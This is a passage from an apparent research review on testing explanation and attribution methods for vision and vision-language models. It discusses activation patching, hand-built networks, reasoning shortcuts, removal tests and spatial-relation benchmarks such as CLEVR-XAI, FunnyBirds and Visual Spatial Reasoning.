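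Tan and colleagues' further checks are more informative. They kept the photograph fixed and computed a heatmap for each of the four possible answers. The compass followed the answer no better than chance (24.9 percent, against 25 percent). They also moved the origin from the anchor to random points. This should have raised the error, but on one dataset the error fell from 58.1 to 54.0 degrees. They conclude that current heatmaps contain little directional structure and mix it with the layout of the image. They don't conclude that the models lack such structure, and one of their results suggests that a model can have it without its heatmaps showing it. Training a model to concentrate relevance on the target raised its accuracy on one dataset from 55.4 to 75.4 percent, but also raised its direction alignment error from 61.1 to 70.0 degrees.

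### Position evidence outside the objects

Researchers use heatmaps and probes to examine a model without changing its internal state. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, used images with three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. Suppose the left square is red and the right one is blue, and a second image has these two swapped. Cui and colleagues replaced the red square's tokens in the first image with the red square's tokens from the second, and did the same for the blue square. The colours stay where they were, but any position information the tokens carry is reversed. If the model uses that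 information, then when asked for the colour of the square to the left of the middle one, it should switch its answer from red to blue.

Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the strips of background around the squares as well switched it. The two interventions differ only in the background, so at least part of the evidence about position must be there. A faithful heatmap for this model would have to put relevance on empty background, which would count as an error when scored against a mask of the objects.

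The experiment locates the evidence only roughly. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the main model in the study, the image is 12 tokens wide and each strip is 4 tokens wide. If the two strips run the full height of the image, together they cover two thirds of it.

Cui and colleagues also found a second source of position information. They removed the order of the squares from the image tokens before the tokens reached the language part of the model. Accuracy fell but stayed above the chance level of one third. Replacing only the squares' tokens in the middle layers now did change the answer. The language part had evidently recomputed the order and stored it in the squares' tokens.

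Information about number can also move between tokens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count objects. Copying a second object's token into the run for a one-object image changed the count from one to two, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the token of the object shared by both images from the one-object run into the two-object run could change the count from two to one, so by then that token carried information about the total. *Getting to the Point* (2026) found a similar two-stage pattern in vision-language models, although the layer where the change happened varied by model. A heatmap computed from a middle layer could therefore mark a single object for an answer that depends on all of them.

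### Adding a relation to a model

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate a relation such as "above" as a function vector, a single list of numbers that they could add to a model. Their generated images show a central object, one object on each of its four sides, and a distractor further away. The prompt contains four example images, each with the names of the central object and the object above it. The model then receives a new image and the name of its central object, and has to infer that it should name the object above.

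To find the heads that carry the relation, Fu and colleagues recorded each head's average output on such prompts. As a control, they wrote prompts whose four examples showed four different relations, so the examples didn't indicate which relation to use. They inserted the averages into runs on these control prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They summed the averages of the ten most effective heads to get the function vector for "above", then added this vector to the model's state in a middle layer on prompts with no examples.

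With objects that had not appeared in the earlier images, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 21.3 percent with four examples and 23.3 percent with the function vector, both close to the 20 percent expected from naming one of the five other objects at random. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the vector on 1,000 training images while leaving the model unchanged, and accuracy rose to 72.2 percent. They also combined the four vectors to handle diagonal relations such as "above left", for which they had trained no vector. The combined vectors scored 45.1 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for four examples.

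The large gains show that the model can pick out the object in a particular direction when that direction is supplied to it. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally does so, because the adjusted vector was trained to produce correct answers. The original vector, which comes from the model's own activity, had a much smaller effect.

### The route a model uses and the routes it could use

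A model may also have several routes to the same answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-4B with generated images of one or two shapes. A vision-language model produces its answer from the last token of the prompt. Information from the image can reach that token directly or through the question's tokens.

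For questions about relations, each pair of images showed the same two shapes in different arrangements, such as a star left of a circle and a star above it, and the question was the same for both. Salazar and colleagues ran the model on one image and replaced the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from the run on the other image. In 98 percent of cases, the model gave the answer for the other image. For questions about the shape of a single object, the same intervention never changed the answer. To check that the model needed the image, they also tested it without one, and accuracy on relations fell from 100 to 25 percent, which is chance.

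Both images contain the same two objects, so a mask score cannot test the difference in their arrangement. The intervention changes only the information about how the shapes are arranged and shows where in the model that information affects the answer. Mask scores could not supply this kind of evidence for the two models in GridVQA-X.

Blocking a route gives different results from copying information along it. When Salazar and colleagues prevented the question's tokens from receiving information from the image, accuracy on relations fell by only 10.5 percentage points. Blocking the direct route, which the model normally uses to name shapes, did not reduce its accuracy on that task. When they gave the model an image of pure noise together with the question tokens from a normal run, it still named every shape correctly, so the question tokens had contained the answer even though the model had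 not been using them. Salazar and colleagues conclude that blocking shows what a model could do without a component, while copying between matched pairs shows what it normally uses.

Salazar and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies that seem to disagree, and attribute the difference to the tasks and datasets. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), which used questions about whether one object was left or right of another, found position information in the words that name the objects. Cui and colleagues, who asked for a colour, found that the last token can get the answer directly from the image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that asking for a colour is really a recognition task, which would explain this result. They also found that when they listed the possible answers in the prompt, the model began to use the question's tokens even for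 naming shapes.

Their generated scenes are a limited test of relations because the anchor is always in the centre of the image, so "left of the circle" and "in the left part of the image" mean the same thing. The model could therefore have answered every relational question without comparing two positions, although it did treat the two kinds of question differently, using the direct route for questions about position in the image.

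### Matching objects or relations

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) uses a test from developmental psychology to measure whether a model matches images by their relations or by their objects. The model sees two example images, both labelled with a made-up word, and has to choose which of two further images the word also describes. The examples might each show three shapes in the order small, large, small. One choice has the same pattern but new shapes, and the other reuses objects from the examples but breaks the pattern, so simply matching objects would not lead the model to the relational choice. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the score is the share of relational choices. Each trial appears with the choices in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second image.

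GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026, chose the relational match every time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so in 42.5 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 99.9 percent when it reasoned step by step. Minegishi and colleagues also checked for a shortcut, because in the original images only the relational match, like the examples, used a single shape throughout. When they removed this clue, the scores of the six models they tested changed by less than two percentage points.

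They measured how similar the open models' internal states for the four images were at each layer. In the larger models, early layers grouped the images by their objects, and later layers by their pattern. They then tested which attention heads affected the choice in Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, by copying in the output of one head at a time from a run with the two choices in the opposite order. Most heads had almost no effect. Copying the output of the strongest head, in layer 28 of 30, cut the odds of the relational choice to about a third.

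Minegishi and colleagues then switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Without the strongest head, the share of relational choices fell from 100 to 86.7 percent, and without the strongest three it fell to 50 percent, which is chance level. When the same model reasoned step by step with these heads still off, the share returned to 100 percent. So these heads matter for direct answers, but the model can also reach the same choice another way, and the researchers leave open how.

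It is less certain that the heads carry the relation itself, because reversing the order of the choices also changes the correct letter from A to B. Copying a head near the output that only passes on the chosen letter would have the same effect, and switching it off would also reduce the model to guessing. When the model reasons in writing, it could copy the letter from its own text and would no longer need such a head. The best evidence that the heads do more than pass on a letter comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles whose answers are grids, not letters. Switching off the three relational heads reduced accuracy there more than switching off three random heads did.

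Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns are too easy for the strongest models, because a model could score 100 percent either by grasping the relation or by using a simpler strategy. They therefore added a test in which the example images share only the number of objects, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. The relational choice is then three green circles, and the other choice is five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the equal number in 99.0 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.0 percent and GPT-5.4 in 82.5 percent. A model might still match the number without counting if three objects always cover less of the image than five.

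Gemma-4-26B, whose attention heads the researchers had studied most closely, chose the equal number in 57.0 percent of cases, close to chance. The researchers measured only the models' choices in this test, so their evidence about heads does not extend to number.

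## Whether the ground truth describes the trained model

A generator assigns every label by a known rule, but a network trained on those labels may compute them differently. Patching experiments can show part of what a network does internally, but most benchmarks don't use them and assume the network follows the generator's rule. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation will differ from the rule and lose points.

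### Counting by area

Suppose each image is 100 by 100 pixels and shows up to nine separate red squares, each 10 by 10 pixels, on a white background. The label is the number of squares. One network might detect the squares and count them. A second might divide the total red area by 100. A third might compute (10,000 − W)/100, where W is the white area. An image with three squares has 300 red pixels and 9,700 white ones, so all three networks output 3, and they also agree on every other image the generator can produce.

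"It adds up the red area" is a faithful explanation of the second network, but it is scored as wrong if the benchmark's ground truth is "it counts the squares". A faithful heatmap of the third network could put all its relevance on the white background, which would give a mass accuracy of 0 if the mask contains the squares. The opposite error is also possible, since a heatmap of the second network that covers the squares evenly gets a perfect score even though this network never separates one square from another.

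An image outside the generator's range would distinguish the networks. Given a single 20-by-20-pixel square, the counting network should output "one", while the other two should output "four".

In their September 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the data, which is the features responsible for the label, from ground truth about the model, which is the features that influence its prediction, even if it has learned the wrong relationship. A generator supplies only the first kind, but testing faithfulness requires the second.

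### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, named the blame problem, which arises when a tester cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault for a poor score. On a relational benchmark the ground truth may also be at fault, since researchers choose which objects go into the mask.

One of Akhavan Rahnama's examples is a generator that makes clusters of points and randomly selects which features matter for each cluster. For one cluster, the ground truth excluded the horizontal coordinate, but the trained network used that coordinate to separate the cluster from its neighbours. An explanation that gave the coordinate high importance would describe the network correctly but score badly.

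Deletion tests have the same problem. Suppose LIME correctly marks a bird's body, the tester blanks out the body, and the network still outputs "bird". This lowers LIME's score, but the network may be responding oddly to a damaged picture.

When an explanation method scores poorly, it can be hard to tell whether the method or the model is responsible. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small tests for explanation methods, includes images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds that give no clue to the label. For a convolutional network, three heatmap methods put 94 to 96 percent of their relevance inside the object. For a vision transformer, the same methods put only 68 to 71 percent there. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses more of the background because attention can connect any two patches. But the scores could look the same if the methods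 explained transformers less accurately.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Building the rule into the model does not guarantee that the ground truth describes how the model works. In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network identifies concepts such as "red" or "square", and a fixed logical program works out the label from them. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, show that such a model can give the right labels while getting the concepts wrong, which they call a reasoning shortcut.

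One of their tests is a variant of Kandinsky Patterns. Each example has three images of three objects each, and every object is a red, blue or yellow square, circle or triangle. The first two images share a pattern, and the model must decide whether the third has it too. A pattern can be that all three objects have the same colour, that exactly two do, or that all three differ. The same three patterns exist for shape.

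This rule depends only on which objects are alike, so the names of the colours and shapes don't affect the label. A network can permute the three colour names in 6 ways and the three shape names in 6 ways. It can also swap the two attributes, reporting colours as shapes and vice versa. Only one of the resulting 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 ways to name the concepts is correct, but all of them give the right label for every possible image.

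Marconato and colleagues observed a model that assigned shape labels by colour, so that every red object was a "square", every blue one a "circle" and every yellow one a "triangle". Given a red square, a red circle and a red triangle, the model labels all three "square" and passes those labels to its logical program, which classifies the objects as matching. The explanation "they are all squares" correctly reports the program's input, but "square" here means red.

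Before training, the researchers labelled the colour and shape of ten objects, all red squares. These labels still leave 8 of the 72 naming schemes possible, including one in which "square" means red. Labels for two more objects, a red circle and a blue square, would in principle rule out all the wrong schemes, but a network needs more examples in practice. When the researchers picked further objects at random, or by a single model's uncertainty, the accuracy of the concepts levelled off at around 75 percent. Their method, BEARS, trains several models (five in this test), rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts, and requests labels for the objects on which they are least certain as a group. With 50 such requests, concept accuracy passed 90 percent. The accuracy of the final labels was high throughout, so it did not reveal the errors in the concepts.

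Concept labels are expensive for photographs but free for generated images, because the scene graph records every shape and colour. But a model's concepts can be checked against the scene graph only if the model reports them, and an ordinary classifier has no output named "square".

### High accuracy on harder data

Defenders of rule-based ground truth can reply that a model's accuracy limits what it can be computing, provided the obvious shortcuts fail on the test data. Another experiment by Marconato and colleagues supports this. They trained models to add two handwritten digits using only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model can get all four right and still misread digits. For example, if it reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, the last two sums still come to 5 and 6. The models got at least 90 percent of these sums right but identified only about 43 percent of the digits correctly.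 On other sums of the same digits, their accuracy was barely above zero.

The near-perfect accuracy of GridVQA-X's relational model is useful evidence for the same reason. Comparing paired models, one trained with a planted shortcut and one without, provides evidence only about that shortcut.

But accuracy cannot distinguish between two methods that always give the right answer. In the counting example, even if the generator varied the sizes of the squares so that total area no longer gave the answer, a network could count corners and divide by four. This gives the correct count whenever the squares don't touch, so accuracy on such images would not reveal that the network was counting corners. A faithful heatmap might mark a patch of 2 by 2 pixels at each corner, or 16 of the 100 pixels in a small square, so its IoU for that square would be 0.16.

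A benchmark can partly allow for differences in what models rely on by accepting more than one answer. *FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, does this in one of its tests. Each of its 50 species of artificial bird has a unique combination of five parts, but a few of these may be enough to identify it. The test lists every sufficient set of parts and compares the explanation with the set it matches best. It leaves out misclassified images, because for those the network need not have used any sufficient set. A relational benchmark could similarly accept either the targets and anchor alone or all the objects that a model might check. But accepting more answers makes it easier for a poor explanation to match one.

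### Networks built by hand

Researchers who set a network's weights themselves don't have to guess what it learned. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional network this way in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*. They argue that adjusting the weights by hand is easier than designing training data that rule out every quirk.

Their images have a 3-by-3 grid of positions. Each position can hold a concept, which is a small pattern of pixels. The first layer detects fragments of these patterns, and later layers combine the results with logical operations. Each neuron computes one operation on inputs a and b, and the network clips the result to between 0 and 1:

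- a AND b is a + b − 1.
- a OR b is a + b.
- NOT a is 1 − a.

One class requires a concept in exactly one of two positions, p and q. The network computes this as (p OR q) AND NOT (p AND q). If only p contains the concept, the OR and NOT terms are both 1, and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If both positions contain it, the terms are 1 and 0, and the output is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This is a very simple counting task, and every weight in the computation is known.

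Two widely used methods, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, did fairly well on pixels that counted in favour of the answer, with a precision of 0.70 each, but their precision was only 0.44 and 0.47 on pixels that counted against it.

Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extended the approach to hand-built vision transformers in *BEAM*. They found that explanation methods highlighted every instance of a concept, even when only some of them contributed to the output. The methods also failed to explain that an image belonged to a class because a feature was absent. Both findings matter for relational tasks, where a distractor often looks just like a target. MultiSHAP also marked matching distractors on GridVQA-X, but the trained model might have examined them. In a hand-built network, researchers can tell from the weights which instances contribute to the output, so they can attribute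 the error to the explanation method.

Knowing the computation doesn't determine how to divide credit among its inputs. Brandt and colleagues trace influence back from the output, using a rule that gives each input of an AND the full influence but divides it among the active inputs of an OR. If both inputs of an OR are active, each gets half, but a test that removes one input at a time would give each zero because the output stays at 1. For an AND, the rule gives both inputs full credit, while Shapley values would give each half.

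The same ambiguity exists in much simpler models. For logistic regression, some researchers use the weights w as the ground truth, and others use each feature's contribution, which is its weight times its value, wx. If two features have weights of 2 and −1 and values of 0.1 and 3, the first has the larger weight, but the second has the larger contribution in magnitude (−3 versus 0.2). Akhavan Rahnama prefers the contributions, since an explanation of one prediction should depend on the input.

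A more serious objection is that hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones. In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues built networks by hand only for tables of numbers, and they also trained an ordinary network on each of the same tasks. In the "interaction" task, one feature's weight depends on another's category. In the "conflict" task, one feature can cancel another's effect. The table shows the average squared error of the explanations, so lower is better. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input, while KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values.

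| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

On the hand-built networks, Integrated Gradients is clearly better than Shapley sampling at interactions and clearly worse at conflicts. On the trained networks both gaps nearly vanish, and the remaining differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gap on conflicts arises because a conflict pushes a hidden neuron in the hand-built network to zero, which blocks the gradient. A trained network probably spreads the conflict over many neurons, so some of the signal gets through. A method's score can therefore depend on how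 someone wired the network, even when the wiring computes the right function. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the trained networks made errors and the researchers still scored them against the intended rule.

Hand-built networks are well suited to finding software faults. On one of them, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, when a correct method should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular library of explanation methods, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. If the network had been trained, a tester might have attributed the same error to the network rather than the software.

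### Removing parts and measuring the effect

FunnyBirds and the September 2026 framework measure how important parts of the bird are to the trained model by removing them and recording the change in the model's output. The model does not have to be accurate, because even a wrong prediction depends on some parts more than others.

To keep the altered birds familiar to the network, Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in their 50,000 training images. For these images, they counted every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer. They tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods on 500 images. One score compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with their ranking by measured effect. All the methods were weak on this score. They often found the important areas but did not reliably show which mattered more.

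The network must train on the altered images, so the procedure can't be used unchanged on a model that someone else has already trained.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same approach to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, with 47 species and six explanation methods. They measured how closely each heatmap overlaps with the true importances (1 is a perfect match) and how well it separates relevant from irrelevant places (0.5 is chance).

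| Method | Overlap | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME ranks last on one measure and first on the other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but then fail to identify the parts that matter. A ground truth taken from the model therefore doesn't produce a single ranking of methods either.

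Removing a part from a silhouette can also add a visible feature, because the researchers remove a part by setting its pixels to the background value. An eye inside the outline of the head is invisible in an intact silhouette, but removing it would leave a hole. The effect of the hole on the model's output would then count as the importance of the eye.

Removal has a more basic weakness for relations, because taking away an object also changes the counts and relations in the scene. Suppose two red squares, A and B, are left of a blue circle, and a third red square, D, is right of it. A perfect network gives its original answer a score of 1, which falls to 0 if the answer changes. The table shows how much the score falls.

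| Intervention | Is there a red square left of the circle? (yes) | How many red squares are left of the circle? (two) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove D | 0 | 0 |
| Move D to the left of the circle | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the circle | no valid answer | no valid answer |

For the first question, removing one square at a time gives every square an importance of zero, even though the answer depends on A and B. For the second question, A and B each get an importance of 1, but this doesn't show whether the network used their position or only their colour and shape. D gets zero when the tester removes it and 1 when the tester moves it. Removing the circle leaves a question without an answer. Researchers could train the network on such scenes, as FunnyBirds does with missing parts, but they would have to decide what the network should reply.

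Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually, which a real model need not do. They consider it too early to evaluate explanations beyond individual parts, because most methods score each feature separately. The best overall result in their comparison came from BagNet, which works quite differently from a network that compares positions because it scores small patches of the image independently and adds up the results.

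Moving objects is a better intervention for relations. If the tester shifts the red square and the blue circle together by the same distance, "left of" stays true, but it becomes false if the tester moves the square past the circle. A network that compares the two positions should respond only to the second move. A network that only checks whether the square is in the left half of the image may respond to both.

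### Comparing scores with measured effects

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested an explanation method directly against measured effects, and the test included position. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking, estimates how strongly a concept such as "red" influences a vision-language model's answer. It first uses a separate image-and-text model to score how well the word fits each image, then finds the direction in the vision-language model's internal activity that best predicts those scores. Finally, it calculates how much a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer.

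The researchers generated simple images with eight pairs of features, including red or green, square or circle, one or many, left or right, and top or bottom. They varied how often each feature went with the label "positive", from always to never, and fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, a fairly old open model, on 400 images at a time. They used five levels for each pair and repeated each level ten times, which produced 400 fine-tuned models. They measured a feature's true effect as the average probability of "positive" on images with the feature, minus the average on images without it. This measure doesn't assume that the model learned what the training data suggested.

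Across all the features, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the other two, left or right and top or bottom, showed no significant positive correlation. One possible reason is that the image-and-text model used in the first step can't distinguish images that fit the word "left" from images that don't, which would leave the later steps without useful input.

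Janizek and colleagues remark that heatmaps excel at showing position. A heatmap shows where an object is, but it would mark the same object if the network had used the object's shape instead of its position. The test also concerns only absolute position, with a single ellipse in the left or right half of the image, so it does not cover the relation "left of".

The six successes also need some caution. For two pairs, the expected words, such as "empty" and "filled", did not work, so the researchers looked at which words scored highest and used those instead, such as "loops" and "spots". The pair "one or many" contrasts a single large ellipse with a cluster of six to ten small ones. A model could tell these apart by size alone, and the measured effect would be the same. Measuring effects on the model prevents errors about what it learned, but only for features that the images separate.

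In a second test, the researchers reversed a feature's connection with the label between training and testing. Visual Concept Ranking got the direction of that feature's effect right in 92 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for a method that only correlated the concept with the model's outputs. The test left out both position pairs.

### The case for formal definitions

All these replies leave open what a correct explanation is. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should answer this question before designing a method. They write that researchers now usually start with an algorithm, which then defines the problem it solves. For example, LIME's inventors never stated which features it should highlight.

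One proposal is for researchers to start by finding out what the users of an explanation need to know. They would then turn this into a formal requirement, design a method to meet it, analyse the method mathematically, and test it on data with a known ground truth. They would improve secondary qualities such as robustness only after these steps.

Different users need different things from an explanation. Suppose a company uses a model to select job applicants. A developer may want a list of all the features the model uses, so they can drop the rest. A regulator wants to know whether an applicant's sex unduly affects the decision. A non-zero weight on sex doesn't settle this, because the model may be using it to remove the influence of sex from another feature. Haufe and colleagues conclude that an explanation of the model alone is often not enough, and that users also need to know how the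 data came about.

The counting example challenges the view that a benchmark should measure only faithfulness. A developer who wants to predict how the network will handle larger squares needs to know that it adds up the red area, while someone who wants to know what the labels mean needs to know that they give the number of squares. Because these questions have different correct answers, the benchmark's makers have to state which question they are scoring.

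Haufe and colleagues' most developed formal requirement is that a feature may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the true label. Many popular methods break this rule by giving importance to suppressor variables. But the rule would not settle the counting example, because the red area and the number of squares are both perfectly associated with the label. It also fits relations poorly. In the XOR task in XAI-TRIS, for example, neither shape alone is associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues present the rule as necessary for the uses they discuss but not as sufficient. They also concede that it is hard to prove that a formal definition captures what users wanted.

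Even with a good definition, they expect only "partial validation" from benchmarks, because no generated dataset can cover every realistic situation, so they want mathematical analysis alongside the tests wherever possible. They see benchmarks as most useful for finding failures, since a single counterexample can refute a general claim. If a method is said to show which objects influenced an answer, but it highlights an object that a hand-built network provably ignored, the general claim is false even if trained networks work differently. A method that passes the same test may still fail on a trained network.

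## Whether results carry over to other models and to photographs

LRP ranked first and Grad-CAM last on CLEVR-XAI, but Arras and colleagues tested only one network, on rendered images of shapes. Anyone using that ranking to choose a method for another network, or for photographs, needs evidence that it still holds there.

### Other architectures

The most direct evidence about other networks comes from *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), in which Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. The photographs came from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes exact outlines of the objects. One network, ResNet-50, is convolutional, and the other seven are transformers or hybrids. ViT-B/16 lets every patch exchange information with every other patch, while Swin-B limits the exchange to small windows.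 Two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which needs less computation and suits small devices.

Nishankar and colleagues first used the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. They ranked the methods on each network and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks, but was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the larger of the two EfficientViTs.

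These correlations may exaggerate the disagreement. The boxes are so large that a random pixel has a 61 percent chance of falling inside one, and on ResNet-50 eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so small differences in score determined their order. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured relevance mass accuracy for six of the methods, using the object's exact outline as the mask. The table compares the two networks that differed most.

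| Method | ResNet-50, box | EfficientViT-B2, box | ResNet-50, outline | EfficientViT-B2, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

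On the outline score, the four gradient methods keep almost the same order, and VarGrad is best or tied for best among them on all eight networks. The reversal comes from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information from the whole image to every position, leaving the last layer's features too uniform for Grad-CAM to locate anything. When they covered parts of the photographs and measured the change in EfficientViT-B2's output, the most important spot was inside the box 88 percent of the time. The network evidently responds to the object rather than the background, so Grad-CAM is probably at fault.

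The networks range from about 9 to 88 million weights, so some of the differences may be due to size rather than design. All the results also come from a single run.

LRP did well on CLEVR-XAI, but that is of little help with most of these networks, because the standard LRP software doesn't run on any of the seven transformers and hybrids. A newer version for attention has rules for only one of them, ViT-B/16, where it scored 0.83 in the pointing game, behind Grad-CAM (0.93), LIME (0.87) and SmoothGrad (0.85).

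Results depend on the measure as well as the network. Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes most when the altered pixels have high relevance. Every method's average was between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. They altered only 224 of 50,176 pixels at a time, which may have changed the output too little to measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Its deletion test favoured versions of LRP, while relatives of Grad-CAM and methods that hide parts of the image did best in the pointing game.

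### Benchmarks that disagree

Benchmarks with a known ground truth should favour similar methods if they measure the same thing. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed 16 such benchmarks for images in February 2026, including CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds. Together, the 16 benchmarks had tested 32 explanation methods. The review recorded which method each benchmark's makers had found best, where they named one, and found no consensus. The only consistent result was that some methods never came first.

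The review shows that the results conflict but doesn't explain why. Each team chose its own networks, images, methods and ways of scoring, and any of these choices could have changed which method came first. A method can also fail to come first because few teams tested it. For relational tasks, the review's description of the ground truths is more informative than its list of winners. In 12 of the 16 benchmarks, the network has to detect whether some element is present, and the correct explanation is that element's location.

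Eleven of the benchmarks work only with their own images. The other five can use a developer's own pictures, mostly by arranging several in a mosaic. If a mosaic contains two cats and two dogs, the heatmap for "cat" should fall on the cats. This tests a method on real photographs without anyone having to draw outlines, but the answer doesn't depend on how the tiles are arranged.

Generated images can also help researchers choose a measure to use on photographs. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted simple shapes onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class. They ran ten heatmap methods on four networks and checked which measures gave good scores to the maps that best matched the shapes. Average Drop, a popular measure that multiplies the picture by the heatmap and records how far the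 class score falls, did worst. A map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score on this measure because it leaves the picture unchanged.

Domeniconi and colleagues proposed a new measure, ARCC, which did best on the generated shapes. On FunnyBirds, which is also a generated dataset, it did no better than ROAD, an existing deletion test that fills deleted regions with values blended from their surroundings.

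### What drawn relations leave out

Generated pictures look unlike photographs, but this may not be the main obstacle to applying the results to photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried a more realistic version of FunnyBirds with photographic backgrounds and textured parts. The networks learned to ignore these additions, and the results for the explanation methods hardly changed.

The relations differ more. CLEVR's four relations are left, right, behind and in front of. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) presents a dataset of 10,972 photo-caption pairs that cover 66 relations, including "facing", "touching", "parallel to" and "far from". Each caption states a relation between two objects, and a model has to decide whether the caption is true.

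Many of these relations require an object to have a front. CLEVR's objects, such as spheres, have none, so a CLEVR scene can't show one object facing another. When an object does have a front, even "left" becomes ambiguous. In one of Liu and colleagues' photographs, a potted plant is to the left of a bench for the viewer but to the right for someone sitting on it. Linguists call the viewer's frame of reference relative and the bench's intrinsic. Of 616 true captions about left and right, 84 percent used the relative frame, 11 percent the intrinsic one, and 5 percent were true in both.

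Liu and colleagues told their annotators to accept a caption if it was true in either frame of reference. The plant therefore counts as both left and right of the bench, so replacing "left" with "right" doesn't reverse the answer the way it does in a generated scene. A correct explanation would have to show which frame the model used. A mask of the plant and the bench can't show this, although relevance on the bench's backrest might be a clue.

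"Close" is difficult because its meaning depends on the scene. Objects two metres apart may seem distant in a kitchen but close in a field, so no fixed number of pixels defines the word. Annotators often disagreed about "near" and "close to". When Liu and colleagues tested models on kinds of objects absent from training, accuracy on distance relations fell from nearly 75 percent to chance. The models are old, but the result fits the idea that people judge closeness partly by what the objects are.

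A generator could easily draw chairs, record which way they face and compute spatial relations in both frames of reference, so Liu and colleagues are too pessimistic about generators when they conclude that rules cannot determine most spatial relations. But a generator cannot compute which frame a speaker had in mind or how near counts as "near", because these depend on people. People do not always agree even about photographs. Liu and colleagues examined 100 captions on which annotators had disagreed and found that about 70 were genuinely ambiguous.

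### Counting and logic in photographs

*COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, June 2026) applies exact rules to photographs. Its ten rules are based on the object labels that people added to COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. "Car Majority" requires more cars than trucks and at least one of each. "Surf Trip" requires equal numbers of people and surfboards, with at least one of each. "Double Serving" requires exactly two of the three categories bottle, cup and pizza.

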